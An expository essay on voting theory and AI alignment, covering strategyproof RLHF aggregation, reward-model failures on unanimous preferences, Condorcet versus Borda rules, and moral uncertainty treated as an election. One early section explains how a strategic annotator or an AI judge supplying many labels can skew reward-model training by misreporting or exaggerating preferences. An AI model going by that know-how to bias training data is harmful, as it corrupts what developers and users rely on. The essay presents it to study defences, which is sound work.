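According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, every strategyproof method in effect gives each participant their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on what the others report. In the three-person example, if the rule picks honesty in the cycle, then honesty is on the first person's menu, but a truthful ballot gets them kindness instead. Nobody has yet found an explicit description of every strategyproof lottery rule for voters who care about expected value.

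### Annotators who misreport

RLHF annotators usually know little about one another's choices, since they see only a few responses to each prompt and no running totals. But they need little information to manipulate the result, because ordinary reward-model training approximates a Borda count. An annotator who wants blunt answers can mark down the most popular gentle answer in every comparison, even against worse answers. If only one annotator judges each pair, no other vote on that pair can offset the false one. The danger is greatest where one contractor or AI judge supplies a large share of the labels, because those labels can function as a coordinated bloc.

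Annotators can also exaggerate the strength of a preference without reversing it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, inconsistent choices between two options indicate a weak preference, so an annotator who always chooses the same option appears to prefer it strongly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine them. As in the linear model described earlier, each annotator puts weights on the features of a response. Two existing methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic annotator can reduce average welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing. In the example that shows this, the annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence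 by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

Complete strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. They convert the training method into a voting rule and use a form of Gibbard's theorem to show that the rule must either always follow one annotator or always choose between the same two responses. Either can result in very low average welfare for the group.

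Their alternative, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's choices most probable. The method works like this:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights, and repeat this for every set of weights within the margins of error.
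3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The average is 0.1, so a method based on averages would favour the feature. If the last annotator pretends that the weight is −3, the average falls to −0.4 and the method would disfavour the feature, but the median stays at 0.2.

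With d features and n comparisons from each annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. With the same qualifications, the loss of average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Keeping the first term small requires many annotators, but the second term grows with their number. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each one must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The developer must also record who made each comparison.

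The method also assumes that a policy can set every feature independently. That may hold for length and formality, but it fails when an assistant cannot be fully honest and fully kind in the same answer, which is the kind of conflict that made a voting rule necessary. A median ignores how strongly the minority feels, so it leads to the best average result only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around the middle.

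In NLHF, the KL penalty provides some protection against misreporting. Ma and colleagues show, for their comparisons of AI agents, that a suitable penalty stops small changes in the votes from moving the equilibrium far. This also limits how much a person can gain by lying. One person among V can change any vote share by at most 1/V. If that person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength τ, the gain from lying is at most 1/(2τV), which is 0.01 with 1,000 people and τ = 0.05.

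The limit on gains from lying grows with the number of liars, so a coalition of 100 people could face no effective limit. A strong penalty can also keep the majority's choice rare if the starting model seldom wrote it. Lowering τ to 0.01 eases that problem but raises the limit on one person's gain to 0.05.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a method that keeps majority rule and is fully strategyproof. They treat deployment as a series of choices between two actions and hold a separate vote on each. The system uses only the direction of each person's preference, so exaggeration has no effect, and a lie about one choice cannot influence another. This works because each vote has two options, as when a kidney allocation system must choose between two patients. But a language model can give countless answers to a prompt, so someone has to decide which two to put to the vote, and that decision can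 determine the result.

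## Estimating majorities from sparse and noisy judgements

The guarantees discussed so far assume that the developer knows which option most people prefer in every pair. A survey about ten principles can supply that information, but an RLHF dataset can't, because a thousand possible responses to one prompt form almost 500,000 pairs and each annotator judges only a few. Ge and colleagues note that such datasets usually don't record who made each comparison, so a voter may contribute a single bit of information. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model has to generalise to responses nobody judged, to new prompts, and to people who were not annotators.

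Finding the majority in even one contest can take many votes. If 60 per cent of people prefer x to y, a random sample of about 65 people has a 95 per cent chance of showing the right majority. If only 51 per cent do, the sample has to be about 6,800 for the same chance.

The choice of which pairs to compare also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that the usual method, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs, wastes many comparisons when annotations are scarce. A method based on Swiss-system tournaments, which also looks for the most informative pairs, did better with far fewer annotations. When annotations were plentiful, a Borda count over every pair also beat the usual method.

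### A reward model with shared weights

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* asks what happens to voting guarantees when a reward model has to generalise. It uses the linear model mentioned earlier, with features x for each response and weights θ for each person. The person's reward for a response is

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

and the person ranks responses by reward. The reward model has the same form, with a single list of weights for everyone. In practice, the features could be the numbers that a pretrained language model computes just before its final layer. Once the developer has fitted the weights, the model can score responses that nobody has judged.

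The drawback is that some rankings become impossible. Suppose the features are honesty, autonomy and kindness. For each feature, one response scores 1 and another scores −1, and both score 0 on the other two features. A seventh response, the compromise, scores ¼ on all three. Three people each care mainly about a different feature, so each has a different favourite but ranks the compromise second. The compromise beats every other response head-to-head, so it is the Condorcet winner.

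However, no weights can rank this response first. Its reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the other six responses always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight. More data would not help, because the model cannot represent the right answer.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* therefore uses a condition that allows for this limit, called pairwise majority consistency. A rule satisfies this condition if it returns the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form a complete ranking, without ties or cycles, that some list of weights can produce. The condition covers the whole ranking, whereas Condorcet consistency covers only the winner. But it does not apply if there is a single cycle among bad responses, even when there is a Condorcet winner.

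### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ordinary reward-model training can violate this condition and even the weaker Pareto condition on unanimous preferences. The following example has four responses, with features measured relative to C. Eighty per cent of people give detail and warmth equal weight. The other 20 per cent dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Learned score |
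|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 600 | −400 | 1.79 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 400 | −200 | 1.08 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks C above D, even with every person's vote on every pair.

On a graph of the two features, A, B and C are far apart and D is very close to C. The pairs that are far apart have the most influence on the fit. A beats B and B beats C, both by 80 to 20, so fitting the model pushes those two gaps in score toward the same size. A and B differ only in detail, while B and C differ in both features, so similar gaps require a low weight on warmth. The fitted weight on warmth is half the weight on detail, but D outranks C only if the ratio is at least two thirds. The model therefore wrongly ranks C above D. Correcting this would barely reduce the loss on that pair, because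 C and D are so close that the model predicts a nearly even vote whichever ranks higher.

This could not happen if each response had its own adjustable score, because training would follow the Borda order, which respects unanimous preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that, with shared weights, the failure affects a wide family of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry and hinge loss. Pairwise majority consistency fails too. In the example, equal weights would produce the majority ranking of A, B, D, C.

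Hollender and Kraiczy compare the size of the weights to a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large gap in either direction, so the weights can't just grow large enough to get every unanimous preference right. Training spends the budget on the comparisons that affect the loss most.

The practical harm in this example is small, since D is only slightly better than C for anyone. The result is more worrying because it suggests that a voting rule's guarantees can disappear when a model with too few parameters imitates the rule.

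### Leximax Copeland

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency for almost any non-decreasing loss. But with shared weights, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate a unanimous preference. The proof uses a Condorcet winner that no weights can rank first, so the rule must put another response above it. For any such response, there is a set of voters with the same majorities who all prefer the Condorcet winner to that response.

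The solution is to use unanimous preferences as well. The resulting rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works like this:

1. Find the majority's choice in each pair, and note the pairs on which everyone agrees.
2. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of contests it wins.
3. Rule out any weights that contradict a unanimous preference.
4. Among the responses that the remaining weights can rank first, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
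5. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each check in steps 4 and 5 is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

The compromise in the example wins all six contests, but no reward model of this form can rank it first. The rule therefore puts the honest response first, with five wins, and the compromise second, even though two of the three people would prefer the compromise.

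The rule satisfies four conditions:

- the Pareto condition,
- pairwise majority consistency,
- majority consistency, which requires a response that most people rank first to come first, and
- winner monotonicity, which requires the top response to stay on top if someone moves it up their ranking.

Like ordinary Copeland, it fails separability, which requires that if two groups separately produce the same ranking, the pooled vote produces it too. A version of Kemeny restricted to possible rankings satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but can reverse a unanimous preference. This is a problem for Soft Kemeny, the training loss described earlier, because it is designed to find the best ranking the model can represent.

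The rule needs to know which option in each pair the majority prefers and which preferences are unanimous, but a sample cannot establish that a whole population is unanimous. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* suggests estimating both from samples, or fitting weights to each person's answers and using them to predict that person's ranking. The paper reports no test on a language model.

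### Richer models and better-chosen comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can both fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have a suitable limit. Three voters and two features are enough in each case. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

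The counterexamples become larger as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A flexible model may therefore avoid these failures when the number of responses is modest, though a language model can always generate more.

Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by changing the data instead. Every comparison has a direction and a length in feature space, given by the difference between the two responses' features. They prove that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs missing from the data, if

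- the comparisons cover all directions evenly,
- they all have the same length,
- at least two voters have different directions of preference, and
- the loss is convex, non-decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before training. In the four-response example, rescaling alone puts D above C. In general it isn't enough, and covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of directions, so it doesn't establish how many comparisons a real dataset would need.

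Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with enforcing both requirements, but they prove that the second, pairwise majority consistency, fails. They also doubt that it is desirable, because it makes the model adopt the weights of a 51 per cent majority completely instead of blending them with the minority's, though supporters of majority rule already accept this.

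*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the conditions into linear programmes. Any solution to the first programme satisfies the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency, and any solution to the second also satisfies Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. If the majorities form a cycle, the method first discards some of them, but never a unanimous one. The compromise example shows that weights alone can't always put the Condorcet winner first, so in such cases the stronger guarantee needs more than a linear score.

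### When a model predicts the votes

The results so far assume that the developer knows the votes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied a system that predicts them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each judged about 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance and the date of the last donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. For a new donation, the system predicts everyone's ranking of hundreds of recipients and combines them with a voting rule.

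The individual models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. To study the effect of the errors, Kahng and colleagues assumed that the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^k, where k is the number of pairs on which it differs from the true ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, errors are common between options that a person ranks next to each other and rare between options that are far apart.

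The Borda count provably tolerates errors in predicted rankings. If two options have sufficiently different average scores, the probability that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. None of the rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency, which include ranked pairs, Schulze, Copeland and Kemeny, has a similar guarantee for wide majorities.

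Suppose a large group ranks 40 options. 55 per cent rank X first and Y second, while 45 per cent rank Y first and X last, so X beats Y by 55 to 45. The model reverses X and Y for 10 per cent of the first group, because those voters rank them next to each other, but almost never for the second group. X's predicted share is then about 49.5 per cent (0.55 × 0.9), so Y wins the predicted vote. Adding voters makes this mistake more certain because nearly all the errors favour Y.

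Borda avoids the reversal in this example only because it ranks Y far above X from the start, which is consistently the wrong answer for someone who thinks the majority should decide. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, since Borda scores and majority margins measure different things. Their simulations, with 100 voters and 40 options, tested only Borda, so they don't show how often Condorcet rules would fail in practice. 412 Food Rescue's system uses Borda, partly because it is easy to explain by showing an organisation's average position among each type of voter.

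The finding applies most directly to systems that predict individual rankings, such as the Habermas Machine. In that system, group members vote on the finalists themselves, so a wrong prediction can remove a good statement early but can't decide the final vote. Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to simulate an election for each user's question doesn't include a final vote by people.

It applies less directly to RLHF, because when annotators compare X and Y themselves, nobody has to predict their votes on that pair. But annotators with mild preferences choose inconsistently, which can also shrink one side's share more than the other's, as in the earlier example about graphic detail. Reward models and preference models also have to predict the results of contests that nobody judged.

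In each case, only fairly narrow majorities are at risk. If a model predicts every voter's choice between two options with at least 90 per cent accuracy, its predictions for a large group will preserve any majority above about 56 per cent. A developer could therefore treat narrower predicted majorities as undecided and ask people directly.

### What a finer representation reveals

The majorities a reward model can detect depend on its representation, the features it uses to tell responses apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score per response can fit, such as cyclic ones.

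The paper's example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with two thirds of the vote. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it predicts an even vote between them. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three but still can't fit the cycle, because the score differences around it always add up to zero.

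The embedding loss fell as the agreement cost rose, both in the earlier tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers and in tests on artificial data. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The paper also shows that training the representation and the scores together doesn't guarantee finding that level.

This is weaker evidence for coarse representations than it appears. A coarser representation hides the disagreement without resolving it. A model with a finer representation can always copy the scores of a coarser one, so its lowest achievable loss on the same data is never higher. In the three-response example, both models do best by predicting an even vote everywhere, so their total losses are identical. An intermediate optimum must therefore have another cause, such as limits on the scores or imperfect fitting.

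### Models that compare pairs directly

Supporters of Condorcet methods can reply that many of these problems come from forcing preferences into one score per response. NLHF's preference model doesn't do this. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a simple version. With two features, it predicts that the share of people who prefer y to z is

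1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = k(y₁z₂ − y₂z₁)

and k sets the strength of the preferences. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and k is 0.8, each beats the next with two thirds of the vote, which is exactly the cycle that a single score couldn't fit. Swapping y and z reverses the sign of s, so the two predicted shares always add up to 1. Shi and colleagues' guarantee about the Smith set depends on this property. With more features, a table of weights replaces k.

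Lee and colleagues prove that small errors in these weights do little harm. They measure how far the trained policy falls short of an even result against its strongest opponent. With a suitable penalty, such as the KL penalty, the shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Without a penalty, the bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

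The result has demanding conditions. The developer must know the right features in advance, the formula must describe people's preferences correctly, and the comparisons must cover the feature space well. The guarantee concerns the equilibrium of the penalised game, which need not favour the Condorcet winner. The bound weakens as the penalty shrinks, so a developer can't remove the penalty and keep the same guarantee.

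Direct preference models also share weights between pairs, so they can presumably still get a unanimous preference wrong. They can't correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators either, which is the problem robust lotteries address.

For a short list of defaults or principles, a developer can avoid much of this by using a model only to suggest a winner and then asking people. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies how many noisy comparisons it takes to find a Condorcet winner when the learner chooses the pairs. The learner can rule out an option by finding one opponent that beats it, and a clear defeat by a third option can show this in fewer comparisons than a close contest with the winner.

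That shortcut assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Without that assumption, the developer has to test the suspected winner against every rival, which means nine contests if there are ten options. If the winner leads each by 60 to 40, about 155 votes per contest, or 1,400 in total, give a 95 per cent chance of getting all nine right. If the leads are 55 to 45, the total rises to about 5,800. A developer could reasonably collect that many votes to set a default that millions of people will use, but not for every prompt they send.

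## Moral theories as voters

Values can also conflict within a single person. Someone who divides their credence between utilitarianism and a theory of rights has to act without knowing which is correct, and so does a developer who must give an AI system one default. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating this problem as an election, an idea he and his colleagues developed in a 2020 book. Each moral theory votes according to its ranking of the options, with a weight equal to the person's credence in it. One option beats another if the person thinks it is more likely to be the better one.

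### When averaging is impossible

If every theory gave each option a number on a common scale, nobody would need a vote. MacAskill and colleagues would then choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option:

expected choiceworthiness of x = sum over theories T of (credence in T) × (choiceworthiness of x according to T)

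Under this formula, an unlikely theory can prevail if its stakes are much higher than those of the other theories. But applying the formula requires knowing how large the gaps between options are within each theory. Utilitarianism provides this information because it also ranks gambles. If saving one person for certain is as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody, the second life adds as much value as the first. Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but doesn't specify which gap is wider.

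The formula also needs a common unit. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose it values a life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug would give each of two people of the same age nine more years. Both theories agree that treating both people is twice as good as treating one, but using the value of treating one as the common unit gives different conversion rates at different ages. For 16-year-olds, that value is √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism and 9 under utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit would be worth 9 utilitarian units. For 64-year-olds, it is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, under prioritarianism and still 9 under utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit would be worth about 17 utilitarian units.

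When theories have their own scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues rescale the values so that their variance is the same for every theory. They use an ordinary voting rule only for theories that provide just a ranking of the options.

Even when moral theories assign numerical values to options, voting has the advantage that a theory's influence can't exceed its credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under expected choiceworthiness, this theory could dominate someone's decisions even if they thought it almost certainly false.

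### Judge

Some philosophers thought that if moral theories couldn't be compared, we could only follow the one with the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with a case they call Judge. Julia is a judge who is very confident that the defendant in a murder trial is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely.

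| Credence | Theory | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | A form of utilitarianism | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 34% | Common-sense morality | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 31% | A theory of strict duties | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Julia would convict if she followed her favourite theory or chose the option most likely to be best, since conviction leads a retrial by 35 per cent to 34. But a retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31 in pairwise comparisons, so every Condorcet-consistent rule selects it. That seems right, because Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best. The Borda count also selects the retrial, so the case doesn't help to choose between Borda and Condorcet.

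The result of following a favourite theory also depends on how finely someone divides theories. Newberry and Ord describe a person with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite, although the person is 90 per cent sure it is wrong. Under a voting rule, the ten versions count together whenever they rank the options the same way.

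### Tactical Decisions

MacAskill and colleagues call Condorcet rules the gold standard in voting theory but reject them for moral uncertainty. They give no weight to one of the main arguments for these rules, their resistance to strategic voting. A moral theory isn't an agent that can misreport its ranking, and the person who holds the theory knows how it ranks the options. So it doesn't matter here that ranked pairs and Schulze are harder to manipulate than Borda.

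MacAskill and colleagues' main objection concerns changes in credence. People revise their moral views as they hear new arguments, so a good rule should satisfy a condition they call Updating Consistency, which says that raising one's credence in a theory, and reducing the others in proportion, must not make the outcome worse according to that theory.

Their example, Tactical Decisions, has a military commander, Jane, who must take aid through enemy territory. She has four options:

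- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction. Ten civilians die, but no soldiers.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory. Ten engineers die, and then ten soldiers on each side.
- C: go in moderately armed. Twenty-five soldiers on each side die.
- D: go in heavily armed. Five of her soldiers and all 100 enemy soldiers die.

Jane divides her credence between five theories. She then hears new arguments for T5, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20.

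| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: minimise all deaths | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| T2: minimise deaths, ignoring enemy soldiers | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T3: like T2, but killing as a means is slightly worse than letting someone die in battle | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T4: minimise all deaths, but never kill civilians as a means | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
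| T5: like T4, but never kill engineers as a means either | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

These credences give the following margins:

| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A by 6/16 | A by 2/20 |
| A against C | A by 6/16 | A by 2/20 |
| A against D | D by 6/16 | D by 10/20 |
| B against C | B by 8/16 | B by 4/20 |
| B against D | B by 2/16 | D by 2/20 |
| C against D | C by 4/16 | C by 8/20 |

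Minimax picks the option with the smallest worst defeat. Before the change, the worst defeats are 6/16 for A, 6/16 for B, 8/16 for C and 4/16 for D, so D wins. Afterwards they are 10/20, 2/20, 4/20 and 8/20, so B wins. But T5 ranks B below D, so Jane's new confidence in T5 has led her to do something T5 considers worse. Ranked pairs and Schulze also switch from D to B. (A footnote in the book gives C's new worst defeat as 5/20 and says that D's is against B, when it is against C. Neither slip affects the winner.)

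The switch happens because the extra credence also supports C, which T5 ranks first. It increases C's margin over D, T5's second choice, so D can no longer win, but C still loses to A and B.

### Why every Condorcet rule has this problem

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner is subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by not voting. A rule that never allows this satisfies the participation condition.

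MacAskill and colleagues leave out the proof as too complex, but Jane's case needs only a few more steps. It helps to count her credence in parts, starting with 16, and to raise a theory's credence by adding parts to it. Suppose a rule satisfies both Condorcet consistency and Updating Consistency. Then x cannot win if some option y beats it by more than y's own worst defeat:

1. Suppose x does win. Add credence to a theory that ranks x first and y second. Choose an amount larger than y's worst defeat but smaller than y's margin over x.
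2. By Updating Consistency, x still wins, because any other result would be worse by that theory's lights.
3. But y still beats x, and the added credence has turned all of y's defeats into wins. So y is now the Condorcet winner and must win, which is a contradiction.

At Jane's original credences, this test excludes A, which loses to D by 6 parts when D's worst defeat is 4. It also excludes C, which loses to B by 8 when B's worst defeat is 6. The rule must therefore pick B or D, and either choice leads to a violation:

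- If it picks D, raise T5 from 1 part to 5. D now beats A by 10 and has a worst defeat of 8, C beats D by 8 and has a worst defeat of 4, and B beats C by 4 and has a worst defeat of 2. Only B can win, and T5 prefers D.
- If it picks B, go back to the original 16 parts and add 1 part of a theory that ranks A, B, D, C. A now beats B by 7 and has a worst defeat of 5, D beats A by 5 and has a worst defeat of 3, and B beats C by 9 and has a worst defeat of 7. Only D can win, and the new theory prefers B.

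Moulin's proof used four options and 25 voters, and a later proof needed only 21. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number to 12 with a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They also used the program to find a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation for four options and up to 11 voters, which showed that 12 is the minimum. Particular rules fail with fewer voters, minimax with seven and Kemeny with four. These limits could reassure a small committee, but they don't help Jane. Credences can take any value, so she is in the position of a very large electorate.

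The number of options matters more. With three options, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny are the same rule as minimax, which satisfies participation if ties are broken in a fixed way. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove that any Condorcet rule that satisfies participation with three options must be minimax or a refinement of it, provided that doubling the electorate doesn't change the rule's result. Black's method, which falls back on Borda scores, therefore fails participation even with three options.

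A violation also requires a cycle or a tie. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner before the change and y is the winner afterwards. Extra credence in a theory that prefers x to y can't have caused this switch, because it would increase x's margin over y. The objection therefore doesn't apply to someone whose theories produce a Condorcet winner at both sets of credences.

It is less clear how much the objection matters when there is a cycle. In elections, the no-show paradox is bad partly because it gives people a reason not to vote. Theories don't choose whether to vote, so MacAskill and colleagues need a different reason to care. They argue that if theories only rank options, the right choice should depend only on those rankings and the credence in each theory, and that it would be perverse for more credence in a theory to count against the options it ranks higher. This is plausible, but T5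 also ranks C above D, so new arguments for T5 are partly arguments against D, and a defender of minimax can say that Jane is responding to them.

### Borda's equal steps

The Borda count satisfies Updating Consistency. Extra credence in a theory adds the most points to its first choice, fewer to its second, and so on, so an option that was already ahead of one the theory ranks lower can only extend its lead. In Jane's case the Borda winner changes from A, T5's last choice, to D, its second. The scores in sixteenths are 27 for A, 26 for B, 24 for D and 19 for C. Afterwards, in twentieths, they are 32 for D, 31 for C, 30 for B and 27 for A. (The book puts B ahead of C because it gives T5 four parts instead of five.)

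Christian Tarsney, who also objected to giving options sizes, argues in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (2019) that Borda gets these results by implicitly turning rankings into quantities that the theories don't contain. With four options, Borda gives the same answer as maximising expected choiceworthiness would if every theory's options were worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 on a common scale. If a theory has no facts about how far apart its options are, equal gaps are no more accurate than unequal ones.

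Maskin's defence of Borda is less helpful for moral theories than for citizens, because citizens presumably have strengths of preference that their rankings can reveal, while a theory that only ranks options has none. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) lists moral uncertainty as a possible application of ordinal voting rules, noting that theories may be intrinsically ordinal and that psychological strength of preference is then irrelevant.

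MacAskill and colleagues can reply that their case for Borda rests on conditions such as Updating Consistency and makes no claim about hidden quantities. But they also rely on Young's cancellation condition, and their defence of it is open to Tarsney's objection. Suppose someone gives 50 per cent credence to the ranking A, B, C and 50 per cent to the reverse. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, though a cautious person might prefer B, which neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people should be neutral about risk when theories provide numerical values, and so should be neutral here too. Neutrality about risk has a clear meaning for quantities, but applying it to ranks seems to assume that the step from first to second is as large as the step from second to third.

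### The uncovered set

Tarsney recommends the uncovered set instead, which drops an option if another covers it by beating both it and everything it beats.

In Jane's case, before credence in T5 increases, B beats both C and D, while C beats only D. B therefore covers C, and the uncovered set is A, B and D. After the increase, B beats only C, and A beats both B and C. A therefore covers B, and the uncovered set is A, C and D. The extra credence in T5 has a sensible effect under this rule, because T5's first choice, C, replaces its third choice, B, in the uncovered set.

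Tarsney says only that the uncovered set mostly avoids MacAskill's objection. The qualification is necessary because whether a change of set is an improvement depends on how a theory compares sets. Brandt and colleagues (2016) consider an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. With four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent rule that returns sets sometimes violates participation for optimists once there are 17 voters and for pessimists once there are 14. Some common Condorcet rules do satisfy participation if voters can treat many pairs of sets as incomparable.

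The greater difficulty is that Jane still has three of the four options left, including bombing the hospital. If she adds a fixed method for choosing one of them, she again has a single-winner Condorcet rule, and Moulin's theorem applies to it.

Another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Hiring Decision, shows the same weakness more clearly. A manager must choose between three job applicants. He gives 30 per cent credence to a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent to one that ranks them C, A, B. MacAskill and colleagues think C is obviously right, because the rankings are rotations of each other and the one that puts C first has the most credence. Minimax and Borda both select C. The uncovered set ignores the sizes of the majorities, so it returns all three applicants, which will not satisfy someone who thinks credence should break the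 cycle.

### What a lottery can guarantee

Maximal lotteries do use the sizes of the majorities. The earlier formula for three-option cycles gives the odds in Jane's case. Before the change, A beats B by 6, B beats D by 2 and D beats A by 6, so the odds are 2 to 6 to 6 for A, B and D. C gets nothing because this lottery has a positive expected margin over it. After the change, B beats C by 4, C beats D by 8 and D beats B by 2, and A gets nothing.

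| Option, in T5's order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1/7 |
| D | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| B | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| A | 1/7 | 0 |

B has become more likely and D less likely, but T5 still prefers the new lottery. The chance of C rises from 0 to 1/7, the chance of C or D stays at 3/7, and the chance of avoiding A rises from 6/7 to 1. The new lottery therefore stochastically dominates the old one, meaning that it is at least as good on average under any numerical values that fit T5's ranking.

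Maximal lotteries satisfy a form of participation in general. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove this for voters in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015), and their argument also works when a theory gains credence.

1. Before the change, p is maximal, so q's expected margin over p is zero or negative.
2. After the change, q is maximal, so q's expected margin over p is zero or positive.
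3. Only the added credence has changed the margin, so the theory that gained it cannot favour p over q.

In this proof, a theory favours one lottery over another if, when one option is drawn independently from each, the first lottery is more likely to give the option the theory ranks higher. In Jane's case, T5 prefers the new lottery's draw with probability 19/49 and the old lottery's draw with probability 12/49. The two draws match the rest of the time.

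Brandl and colleagues also prove a converse, that a Condorcet-consistent rule for rankings must return maximal lotteries if it meets their version of participation, which covers groups of voters as well as individuals, and if copying the whole electorate doesn't change its result.

This guarantee is weaker than stochastic dominance. Brandt and colleagues proved in 2016 that no Condorcet-consistent lottery rule can always deliver stochastic dominance with four or more options and 12 or more voters. T5 did well by the stricter standard in Jane's case, but in other cases the new lottery may be worse for a theory that gains credence, for some ways of assigning numbers to its ranking.

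### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in that theory, and the delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote.

Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This stops a theory with 51 per cent of the credence from deciding everything. It also gives large parties a reason to bargain with small ones, since every vote for an unwelcome option raises its chance of winning.

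If the delegates didn't bargain, this would be random dictatorship. Raising T5 to 5/20 would then increase the chance of C from 1/16 to 5/20 and reduce every other option's chance by a fifth, so T5 would always benefit. But random dictatorship isn't Condorcet-consistent. In Judge, it would have a 35 per cent chance of convicting a man Julia believes is innocent.

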